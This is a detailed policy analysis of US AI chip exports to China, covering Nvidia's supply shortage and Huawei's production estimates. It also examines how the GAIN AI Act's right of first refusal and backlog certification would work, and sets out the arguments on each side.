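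A shortage of power also makes the newest chips more attractive. A million H200s draw 0.7 gigawatts by themselves, and perhaps twice that with the rest of the servers and the cooling. They use about as much power as the 490,000 Rubins but provide less than a quarter of the TPP. A company with a fixed supply of electricity therefore has a strong reason to use it for Rubins, and may even replace working Hoppers to free up power.

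Power is probably not the main limit on Nvidia's sales overall. If it were, customers would have cut their orders to match the space they had, and Nvidia would have chips to spare. Instead, Nvidia reports that customers want far more chips than it can make. Power may still be the tighter limit for particular companies or regions, and those companies may be ordering early to have the chips when their buildings are ready.

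If electric power did become the main limit on using chips in the United States, American orders would fall and a priority rule would automatically block fewer sales abroad, as long as American buyers ordered only the chips they could use. If they also ordered chips that would sit in storage, the rule would continue to keep those chips from buyers abroad who could use them immediately.

Where a sale to China does displace another buyer, that buyer would often be in an allied country. Nvidia earned 47% of its revenue in the United States in 2024, according to American Action Forum. If the chips freed by refusing a Chinese order were split in the same proportion, about half would go to Americans. Much of the rest would go to projects such as the national data centres that governments in Europe and Asia are supporting. Nvidia's business from such projects more than tripled in the year to July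 2026.

### Whether Chinese orders make supply grow

In most industries a large new customer leads suppliers to expand. If Chinese companies order 100,000 chips and the suppliers build enough extra capacity for 60,000, other buyers lose only 40,000. In time they might lose nothing, and they could gain if the Chinese orders paid for factories that kept running after those orders ended.

Nvidia has relied on a version of this argument. When Chinese companies placed large orders for the H200 at the end of 2025, it said that it was managing its supply chain so that licensed sales would have "no impact" on American customers. A source told Reuters that the company was leaning towards adding capacity, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA H200 AI GPUs Witness Massive Demand In China*. Nvidia's claim is more believable for the H200 than it would be for Rubin, because the H200 uses an older manufacturing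 process for which TSMC is more likely to have spare capacity. The memory for additional H200s would still have to come from the same three companies.

Supply hardly responds to demand over a few months, because new capacity takes too long to build. A Chinese order filled from new production in 2026 therefore had to use mostly capacity that already existed.

Over several years, supply does grow quickly. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026, though part of that came from higher prices. The company keeps paying to expand supply, and recently announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to increase production of substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server. But suppliers were already expanding for customers outside China, and at least $85 billion of unmet demand gave them reason enough to build as quickly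 as they could. Chinese orders worth a few per cent of sales would add little to that incentive. They would matter more if demand weakened and suppliers began to doubt that they would have enough orders to fill new factories, but by then the shortage would be ending.

Nvidia's forecasts also suggest that large sales to China would eventually reduce supply for other buyers. In both August and November 2026, it left licensed H200 sales to China out of its outlook while describing supply for everyone else as short. It has therefore been booking capacity on the assumption that it will make no such sales. If it resumed them on a large scale, it could first sell its remaining H200s, but after that the chips would have to come largely from capacity meant for other customers.

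## Whether it matters which country gets the chips

Selling a chip to China may leave another buyer without one, but that concerns national security only if the United States is worse off when the Chinese buyer gets the chip. Those who think so usually rely on four claims:

1. Computing power limits how much AI a country can train and run.
2. China cannot yet make enough good AI chips itself.
3. Each chip sold to China therefore narrows the American lead.
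4. The same chip does more for American security if an American or allied company uses it.

Nvidia and several critics of the GAIN AI Act argue that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, and that refusing to sell pushes them towards Huawei. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser when it approved H200 sales, has made the same argument.

### Whether computing power is what China lacks

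Chris McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that China matches or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, and trails only in computing power. McGuire, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, notes that the computing power used to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A country whose chip supply grows much more slowly will struggle to keep up.

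Chinese developers describe the same problem. DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) quotes Lin Junyang, an AI lead at Alibaba, acknowledging that American computing power might be ten to a hundred times greater than China's. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power. These statements are fairly good evidence because companies don't often tell the public that they expect to lose, although developers who want Beijing to let them import chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

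DeepSeek is also the main counterexample. Early in 2025 it released a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly using far fewer chips, which suggested that clever methods could replace hardware. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes this success partly to failures in earlier export controls. American companies can also use the same methods on many more chips.

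China can still build good models when chips are short, but the shortage limits how large those models can be, how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers the models can serve. The CSIS paper supports export controls but predicts that they will "at best" slow Chinese efforts.

### How many chips China can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, the country's most advanced chip manufacturer, now makes most of the processors for Huawei's AI chips. American and allied export controls deny SMIC the best chipmaking machines. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

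In the most detailed recent estimate, the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would together have the total processing performance (TPP) of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or the same number of H200s, which have more memory but the same TPP. By this measure, Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch's range of uncertainty.

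High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is Huawei's tightest constraint. The table shows where Epoch thinks Huawei gets the memory for its 2026 chips. The last column is calculated from Epoch's figures for each model's speed.

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | Combined TPP, in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 340,000 |
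| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about a seventh of the total. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect, but Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch's smuggling figures are much less certain. It infers them from jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls them "highly speculative".

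Epoch also estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H200s' worth of chips a year by 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The forecast assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei gets about two thirds of it. It leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, so Huawei's actual output will probably be higher. Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's if measured by memory speed, which often matters more for running models.

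Earlier estimates for 2026 range from less than half of Epoch's figure to about one and a half times as much. Lewis cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which averaged other people's forecasts and got the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. McGuire gave a median and a high estimate in numbers of chips, which the table converts using Epoch's chip speeds.

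| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Combined TPP in 2026, in H200s | Later output, in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, relayed by Lewis | Not given | 390,000 | Not given |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 650,000 | 1 million in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 1.3 million | 2 million in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 1 million in 2028, with Chinese HBM only |

Estimates of how much computing power Huawei can supply depend heavily on whether they include chips with slower memory. Epoch estimates that one such chip, the 950PR, alone provides almost as much computing power as CNAS expected from Huawei's whole output.

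Analysts also disagree about whether SMIC can make enough processors. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of that year, which would leave memory as the only serious limit. JP Morgan's analysts were more cautious. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, they estimated that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months for similar work. If SMIC is the bottleneck, extra memory will help Huawei less than Epoch's forecast implies.

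So far Huawei has outproduced most forecasts. McGuire called 800,000 chips in 2025 an aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch now believes Huawei made that many. But this has hardly changed the comparison with Nvidia, whose output has also grown quickly. In McGuire's high case, Huawei produces about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, close to Epoch's estimate.

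Other Chinese companies add less than Huawei. JP Morgan expected Cambricon, one of Huawei's main domestic rivals, to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026 and up to 480,000 in 2027, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Those figures count processors without memory, which Cambricon still has to find. Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing production, so the country's total for 2026 would be equivalent to roughly 1.1 million H200s.

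Some analysts think China will catch up soon. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, predicts that Chinese AI processors will stop depending on foreign technology in 2027 or 2028. Huawei plans to make up for weak chips by linking large numbers of them. It is due to start shipping systems of 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia links 72 in its main system. Epoch considers linking chips the area where Huawei competes best, but larger systems don't help if Huawei can't make enough chips to fill them.

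The outlook for 2030 is much less clear. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s that year. That would still be far below Nvidia's output, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026. It would probably be enough for China to do a great deal without American chips.

### What H200 sales would add

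By May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved 879,868 chips for China, almost exactly Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output for the year. The legal cap is slightly higher, the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s according to CNAS (2026). If every approved chip reached its buyer, Chinese companies would get about 1.8 times as much new computing power in 2026 as they would from Chinese chips alone. A comparison of memory speed gives a similar result.

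Lewis, using CNAS's lower estimate of Chinese output, expected such sales to roughly triple the supply. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, concluded that about 890,000 chips would "seriously boost" China's most advanced AI work. McGuire considered much larger sales of 3 million H200s in 2026, which would give China more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch's newer figures are consistent with this, but Washington has approved fewer than a third as many chips as McGuire considered.

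If Beijing admits fewer than 200,000 of these chips, as one report suggested it might, they would add less than a fifth to China's own production.

How much this narrows the American lead depends on how you measure it. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 21 times China's domestic production. Adding every approved chip to China's side would cut the ratio to about 12. The ratio isn't an exact comparison of the two countries, since Nvidia sells to the whole world and other American companies make AI chips too. But it shows that sales could almost double China's new supply and still leave a large gap.

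The effect could be greater for individual developers. The 150,000 chips approved for Tencent would have more than half the computing power of xAI's Colossus, which McGuire described in December 2025 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. One company could use that many chips to train a single large model, even if China as a whole remained far behind.

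A sale adds less to China's computing power than the chips' full capacity if the buyer would otherwise have rented or smuggled chips. A Chinese company that buys 10,000 H200s and gives up 6,000 rented ones in Malaysia has gained only 4,000. However, Washington can cut off rented chips more easily than chips in Shanghai. The November 2026 rule on remote access also makes renting harder, so the share of each sale that is a real gain for China should rise.

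### Whether the chips do more for security in American hands

The most direct evidence for this claim is who the buyers are. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were all approved to buy chips and are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Inquisitr. The department added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The licences forbid military use, but American officials have few ways to check what happens to a chip once it is in China.

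IFP, a think tank that favours tighter controls, also calculates that the memory in H200s made for China could provide more computing power if it were used in Blackwells for other buyers.

A priority rule puts American buyers first regardless of how they will use the chips. The buyer could be a defence contractor or a company that uses the chips to choose which advertisements people see. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argues in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that the bill would protect American customers more than national security, because it also covered chips that the government already considered safe to sell. Another CSIS article, *Export Controls*, asks whether the government should use security controls to direct what chip makers produce and for whom.

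Supporters can reply that a country's total computing power matters more than any one chip. A country with more computing power will probably have better models, and its armed forces and intelligence agencies can use models that companies developed for other purposes. This seems right in general, but it doesn't show how much security the country gains from another 100,000 chips in commercial data centres. This claim has the least evidence of the four.

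### The case for selling

Critics of the restrictions agree that Chinese developers want American chips, and they think the United States should take advantage of that. According to Khawam, Sacks thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which gives Washington leverage, than to give China more reason to build its own.

Software is central to this argument. AI developers usually program Nvidia chips with Nvidia's CUDA software, and moving to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes a lot of work. Epoch says DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run. Huawei says 5,270 developers use its AI chip software each month, a small number for a company that wants to replace Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

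If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia chips, more of them have to switch to Huawei's. They then find faults in CANN, Huawei's software for programming its AI chips, Huawei fixes them, and the next company has an easier time. Epoch thinks that export controls have worked, but it describes this cycle as a realistic way for Huawei's software to catch up. Huawei's Ascend 950 chip also has new circuitry for the style of programming used by CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent of CANN. Once developers have rewritten their programs and learned the new tools, they may not return to Nvidia even if Washington lifts the controls.

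Sales to China could also take revenue from Huawei that it could otherwise spend on better chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, and quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying his company had "dropped to zero" in China. Futurum puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The later figure equals about $19 billion a year, so the two sources can't be measuring the same thing, but both suggest a large business that grew quickly under the controls.

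The same concern extends to other countries. Howell quotes Sacks as saying that Washington should judge export controls by their effect on America's share of the world market. Sacks worried that in five years developing countries might be running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's systems. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

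Brookings argues that even a priority rule might make an American chip maker leave China to avoid the rule's disclosure requirements. Its departure would "cede an enormous market" to competitors and encourage an AI industry based on foreign technology. Howell adds that American chip makers would have less money for research if they lost foreign sales.

Huang has made the argument most prominently. In 2025 he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and said that protecting Chinese chip makers from American competition only made them stronger abroad, according to the Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal and returned in late November 2026, and some lawmakers now question his motives for lobbying. Nvidia's financial interest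 was already obvious, and it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The claim about research money is weak during a shortage. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, refusing a Chinese order mostly changes who pays for the chips. The claim would be stronger if supply caught up with demand and Nvidia had chips that only Chinese companies wanted.

The claim about Huawei's revenue has a similar problem. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Tencent doesn't take an order from Huawei, though it may force Huawei to charge less. It also adds its full computing power to China's supply. If Huawei has unsold chips, the H200 may replace one of them, which hurts Huawei more and strengthens Chinese AI less.

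In 2026 Huawei was short of memory and Chinese companies were short of chips, which strengthens the case for refusing to sell to China. By 2030 the situation could be reversed. People who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive will therefore worry more about China's computing power, while those who expect a competition lasting decades have more reason to worry about Huawei's market share.

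### Beijing's plan to replace foreign chips

Selling chips to China can keep it dependent on them only if its government lets companies buy enough. Beijing has said it wants to replace foreign chips. Khawam reports that Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that China imports chips "to catch up better" and expects to take the lead eventually. Beijing told companies in 2025 not to buy the H20 and held back most H200 imports in 2026. It has also considered making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*.

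Observers disagree about what the refusals mean. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* took Beijing's 2025 order to stop buying Nvidia chips as a sign of confidence in Chinese ones. McGuire thought the order was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because China was so short of computing power that it could use any American chip.

McGuire looked right in December 2025, when Washington offered the much stronger H200. But Beijing then restricted the H200 as well, and Chinese companies went without large amounts of computing power for most of 2026. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell chips, though its companies lose computing power while it waits. More likely, it wants both to get the best foreign chips it can and to keep enough customers for Huawei.

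If Beijing allows imports only where Chinese chips fall short, American sales will fill the gaps in China's supply without taking many customers from Huawei. China would get the computing power without becoming very dependent on American chips, which would weaken the argument that dependence justifies the sales.

American policy, such as the brief halt to H20 sales in 2025, has also given Beijing reasons to be careful about relying on American chips. A threat to cut off supplies may work once or twice, but each threat gives the buyer another reason to find a different supplier.

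Refusing to sell may well speed up China's efforts, but it didn't start them. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, four years before the first broad American controls on AI chips.

Sacks is right that Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia. They have placed large orders for its RTX Pro graphics cards, and Epoch reports that Chinese AI developers use Nvidia chips when they can get them. But this preference has survived four years of restrictions, so it is not clear that Washington needs to sell China hundreds of thousands of H200s to preserve it.

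### Why some prefer last place to a ban

People can support a priority rule without settling most of this dispute, as long as they believe that a chip is better used by an American or allied buyer than by a Chinese one. The rule doesn't require them to believe that a chip nobody else wants would do harm in China, so someone who accepts part of Sacks's argument could support it and agree to sell China whatever is left.

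The idea also appeals to people who care mainly about fairness to American companies. FDD Action argues that these companies shouldn't "have to wait in line" behind customers in countries such as China. But it doesn't think priority for American buyers is enough for every chip, and it supports the AI OVERWATCH Act partly because the bill would also ban sales of the most powerful chips to those countries.

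A priority rule offers less to those who want China to depend on American chips. A Chinese company that gets only leftover chips can't plan a data centre around them, because its supply may stop whenever American demand rises. Brookings makes a similar point about the GAIN AI Act, under which Chinese buyers would negotiate knowing that an American company could take the chips instead. In either case, Chinese buyers would have good reason to order from Huawei as well.

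McGuire thinks a ban on all AI chip sales to China is the only sensible policy. After BIS published its January rule, which includes a form of priority, he wrote that no such policy could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security", as Khawam reports. If Chinese computing power is the danger, selling Tencent an H200 that no American buyer wanted is as harmful as selling it one that an American start-up had ordered.

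This objection is sound if chips sold to China do narrow the American lead, and it applies especially to the H200, which few American buyers still want. While the shortage lasts, though, a priority rule that covered all chips made with the same memory and packaging would block most new production for China, much as a ban would. The two policies would differ mainly in how they treated chips already in stock.

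## The right of first refusal in the GAIN AI Act

The legal definition of a customer who is still waiting largely determines how closely a priority rule resembles a ban. The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act) would add such a definition to American export law. Its best-known feature is a *right of first refusal*, a buyer's right to purchase goods before the seller may sell them to someone else.

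The bill exists in several versions, none of which has become law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, filed the amendment printed in the Congressional Record on 2 September 2025. Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 5885 in the House on 31 October. On 6 November, Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced S. 3150, the most recent version.

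### What S. 3150 requires of a seller

S. 3150 would require a licence to send AI chips to any company that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or has its ultimate parent there. The countries of concern, about two dozen by Brookings' count, are those in Country Groups D:5 and E, plus Hong Kong and Macau. The bill covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 or a memory speed of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. The H20 has a low TPP but is covered because of its memory speed. The bill excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

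Before applying for a licence, the seller must publish a notice that the chips are available and give Americans at least 15 business days to inquire and ask to buy. It must then give preference to any American who asks for some or all of the chips. The buyer loses this preference unless it takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days of asking. If someone asks on the last day of a notice lasting 15 business days, the seller may have to wait a total of 30 business days, about six weeks.

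The seller must also certify that it has no backlog, meaning no documented request from an American buyer that it has failed, or will fail, to fill within "commercially standard" times. A purchase order, an enforceable contract or another ordinary commercial document is enough to document a request. Read literally, this definition makes even one late order a backlog. Late orders for other chips also count if those chips are comparable to the ones on offer and rely on a similar production process, infrastructure or supply.

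The seller must also certify that it cannot reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog in the next 12 months or reducing critical production capacity for Americans. What is reasonably foreseeable depends on what the seller knows, including what it has told investors.

Finally, the seller must certify that it isn't giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gives Americans. This applies to buyers in any foreign country, so a special discount on the same chip for a customer in France could block a sale to China. The bill doesn't say whether an ordinary bulk discount would count.

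If the application lacks the certificate, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must deny the licence. The September and November texts leave officials no discretion, although American Action Forum describes this as a presumption of denial. If the seller does provide the certificate, BIS would review the application and could still refuse the licence on security grounds, as it can now.

### One sale of 10,000 chips

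Suppose an American company agrees to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company for $25,000 each, or $250 million in total, and publishes its notice on a Monday.

On the fifth business day, a start-up asks for 200 chips. A university asks for 100 on the tenth day, and an American cloud company asks for 4,000 on the fifteenth, just before the window closes. The start-up pays a deposit within a week. The university loses its preference because its purchasing office hasn't approved the order by day 25. The cloud company signs a contract on day 28, two days before its own deadline. American buyers have taken 4,200 chips, which leaves 5,800 for China.

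The seller now has to certify that it has no backlog. Suppose an American hospital group ordered 64 Blackwell chips last year and the seller is three months late in delivering them. Blackwells and H200s share so much of their production that the hospital's order probably counts as backlog. The seller can't truthfully sign the certification, so all 5,800 chips have to wait.

A seller with one small order outstanding can clear its backlog by delivering it, but a seller with thousands outstanding can't, and the backlog clause then works as a ban. The right of first refusal adds little in that case, because the seller can't export to China whether or not anyone answers the notice. It matters more when no American order is late. By then, most Americans who want chips have ordered them, so the notice mainly helps those who hadn't ordered or didn't know the chips were for sale.

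If the hospital has its chips and the seller foresees no new backlog, the application for 5,800 goes to BIS.

### What changed between September and November

| | September amendment | H.R. 5885 (October) | S. 3150 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the notice contains | Price, quantity and other terms | BIS decides | BIS decides, but cannot require commercial secrets |
| Time to ask for chips | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
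| Time to take steps to buy | No deadline | 15 business days | 15 business days |
| Terms for the American buyer | Those offered to the Chinese buyer | Those on offer | Not stated |
| Definition of backlog | None | Documented request, not filled in standard time | Documented request, not filled in standard time |
| Other chips that count | "Comparable" ones | "Comparable" ones | Comparable ones with similar production or supply |
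| How far ahead the seller must look | No limit | 12 months | 12 months |

Many of these changes address complaints from the chip industry. Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to congressional leaders on 5 September that no company could realistically sign the certificate in the September text.

One complaint was that sellers would have to publish confidential prices and customer details, which might also raise antitrust problems. If AMD could see the price of every Nvidia sale to China, the two companies could coordinate prices without speaking to each other. S. 3150 therefore states that sellers need not publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. Brookings still criticised the bill in December for "compelled public disclosures". That objection fits the House version better because it has no such protection. Even under S.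 3150, a notice would reveal that a sale was pending.

Secrecy puts small buyers at a disadvantage. American Action Forum lists "opaque pricing" among the reasons that start-ups struggle to buy chips. The September notice would have shown start-ups what a large customer was paying. Under S. 3150, they would have to ask the seller and would have trouble checking the answer.

S. 3150 also dropped the requirement that Americans match the Chinese buyer's terms. In an ordinary right of first refusal, the holder can take the goods by matching an outsider's offer. S. 3150 requires only that the American ask for the chips and take steps to buy them. If a Chinese company has agreed to pay $25,000 a chip and an American offers $20,000, it is unclear whether the American still comes first. The ban on better terms for foreigners doesn't settle the question, since the foreigner is paying more. BIS would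 probably have to settle it in its regulations. The House bill avoids the problem by giving preference only to Americans who accept the terms on offer.

The September amendment would have required BIS to set up an online portal where sellers would list planned exports and Americans could request the chips. It would also have required BIS to allow small requests to be combined until they matched the full quantity for sale. S. 3150 includes neither provision. Combining requests matters less under S. 3150 because the bill gives preference to a request for any quantity. Losing the portal affects small buyers more, because a university that could have checked one website may now have to follow every seller's notices unless BIS collects them in one place.

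Neuffer also warned that the normal time needed to make a chip might count as a backlog. The November definition allows for standard production and delivery times, but sellers and officials may disagree about what is standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supports the bill, noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out about 12 months ahead in late 2024. The group treated this as proof of a backlog, but a seller might consider it the normal wait.

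Some customers choose a distant delivery date. For example, a company might order chips in 2026 for a building due to open in 2028. Such an order shouldn't count as a backlog if the seller could deliver sooner, but the bill doesn't address this case.

S. 3150 closed a large gap by counting chips that share production. Under the September wording, a seller could have argued that a Blackwell isn't "comparable" to an H200, so only late H200 orders mattered. Few Americans order H200s, so the test would have been easy to pass. The new wording makes that argument hard for Blackwells but leaves it open for Rubin chips, which share only part of their production with the H200. To count, Rubins must also be comparable. S. 3150 doesn't define that word either, so a seller could argue that a Rubin isn't comparable because it is far more powerful. This question will matter more as more American orders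 move to Rubins.

The twelve-month limit on forecasts is a sensible fix. The September version required the seller to state that it could not foresee a backlog, however far off. Twelve months covers most of the time between ordering wafers and delivering chips, but not a factory expansion that takes two years, so a seller could commit capacity to China now and leave Americans short later.

Neuffer objected that the September text would extend licensing to chips for games consoles and to more than 140 additional countries. S. 3150 covers only data-centre chips and requires licences only for countries of concern and companies based there. It might cover the RTX Pro graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered, depending partly on how Nvidia markets them. The senators also removed the September text's declaration that the government should refuse licences for the strongest chips.

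S. 3150 is broader in one respect, because it covers Chinese-owned companies wherever they are. The September right of first refusal applied only to sales into the listed countries, so it would not have covered sales to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

S. 3150 only partly addresses Neuffer's complaint about transfers within a company. It exempts products that a company designs and makes exclusively for its own use. The exemption would cover a cloud company's private chip design, but not an H200 that Nvidia sends to its own engineers in Shanghai, because Nvidia also sells the H200 to customers.

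### Requests that may not be serious

Neuffer wrote that under the September text, any American could "indefinitely halt" an export merely by signalling an interest in buying. This was partly right, because the text set no deadline for completing the purchase and did not define a backlog, so one unanswered inquiry might have held up a sale for months. But to claim the chips on offer, an American had to ask for them on the published terms, not just signal interest.

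S. 3150 limits the delay. A buyer who requests chips but takes no material step toward buying them loses the preference after 15 business days, and BIS must set conditions for exporting when a request was not made in good faith. BIS would also have to define a material step. Accepting a 1% deposit would let a speculator tie up $250 million of chips for $2.5 million, but many honest buyers couldn't arrange full payment in three weeks.

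The backlog clause is easier to abuse. Suppose an American who opposes all sales to China sends Nvidia a purchase order for 1,000 Blackwells at half the usual price, for delivery within a normal lead time, and Nvidia ignores it. On a literal reading, Nvidia then has a backlog, because it has not filled a documented order from an American buyer. The instruction to BIS about good faith covers requests made under the right of first refusal and doesn't mention the backlog. BIS could probably fix this by regulation, for instance by counting only orders at the seller's usual prices, but a seller would want to see that rule before signing anything.

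The bill also does not require American buyers to use the chips. A broker could claim all 10,000 H200s and resell them. To send them to China, the broker would need its own licence and certificate, but a dishonest one might skip the licence because H200s sell for a high price on China's unofficial market.

### A seller that always has a backlog

Nvidia was telling Congress in 2025 that it had plenty of chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that if that was true, the bill would cost Nvidia almost nothing, because the company could fill every American order and then export the rest. Nvidia could object to the paperwork, but it could not easily claim both that Americans had all the chips they wanted and that serving them first would end its sales to China.

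By August 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect a long shortage. S. 3150 specifically counts information given to investors, so Nvidia could hardly certify in December 2026 that it foresaw no backlog for 12 months. Nvidia's best argument would be that customers were receiving their chips within standard times, even though they would buy more if they could. If BIS rejected that argument, Nvidia could not get licences for China until the shortage had nearly ended.

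Supporters of the bill may consider that the right result, but it means they can't describe the bill in late 2026 as a mild rule about the order of deliveries. Brookings adds that a backlog can come from trouble at an outside factory, which a chip designer can neither predict nor fix. A month of production problems at TSMC could therefore stop sales to China even if the chips for China were already in a warehouse.

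A seller could shrink its backlog without making more chips by raising prices until fewer Americans order, or by announcing longer delivery times and calling them standard. It could also avoid the backlog test by letting another company export the chips, because S. 3150 applies the test to the licence applicant. If Nvidia sold H200s to a server maker and the server maker applied for the licence, Nvidia's late orders would not count. The rule on future production capacity might still apply to the sale, because it protects capacity for Americans in general, but only to the extent that the server maker knew about the problem.

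The same wording makes each chip designer responsible only for its own customers. AMD could fill all its American orders and export to China while Nvidia's American customers waited, even if both companies were competing for the same memory. Again, only the capacity clause could prevent this, and BIS would have to decide what "critical" capacity means.

### Whether start-ups and universities would gain

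The September findings listed small businesses, start-ups and universities as the buyers American policy should help. When the Senate passed the bill, Warren said they should not have to wait behind "China's tech giants" (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The bill would move them ahead of those companies, but not ahead of American tech giants.

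A large American cloud company might ask for all 10,000 of the H200s while 50 start-ups ask for 200 each. Neither S. 3150 nor the House bill allows officials to choose among these buyers, and neither sets rules for how the seller must choose. The seller has good commercial reasons to sell everything to the cloud company, since one large contract is simpler than 50 small ones and the cloud company will buy again next year.

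Without the ban on officials choosing among buyers, BIS could end up deciding which American AI companies get chips, and those companies would lobby it for favorable decisions. But the ban also leaves sellers with all the power they have now, which may explain why the likely beneficiaries of the bill were so quiet. As of October 2025, according to Transformer, none of the leading AI developers had published a formal position on it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the developers didn't want to offend Nvidia: "They can move you to the back of the line."

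The deadlines would be another problem for universities. A public university may need competitive bids or a grant agency's approval before it can spend several million dollars, and 15 business days is very little time for either. The large cloud companies, by contrast, employ full-time chip buyers.

Small buyers might gain more from the backlog clause, because a late order of any size can block an export licence. A seller that wants to export 5,800 chips has a strong reason to deliver the hospital's 64 first, and the start-ups that missed out on the H200s could put themselves in the same position by placing documented orders. This works only when a few late orders are blocking the licence. If the seller also owes a cloud company 200,000 chips, it still can't get the licence after delivering the hospital's 64. Start-ups would therefore probably gain mostly as renters in the conditions of 2026.

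### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

The bill attracted an unusual mix of supporters. Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, co-signed the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, co-sponsored S. 3150 with the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrat Chris Coons. Banks described it to a right-wing podcast audience as "simply an American first amendment", while Warren spoke about small firms. People could favour the bill to keep chips from China, to secure more of them for American companies, or both.

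The timing also helped, because the administration had just reopened H20 sales and Nvidia was developing a Blackwell chip for China, the B30A. MacKenzie noted in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that the B30A would be more powerful than both the H20 and the H100. With a priority rule, the bill's supporters could restrain such sales without openly asking Republicans to reverse the president's decision.

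Nvidia opposed the bill from the start. It said in a statement to Tom's Hardware that its sales abroad "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" (*'Doomer science fiction'*, 2025), and it accused the bill's supporters of misleading Congress about supply. Nvidia also compared the proposal to the worldwide licensing in the AI Diffusion Rule. The comparison had some merit for the September text, which would have required licences for most countries outside a group of close partners, but it has much less for S. 3150.

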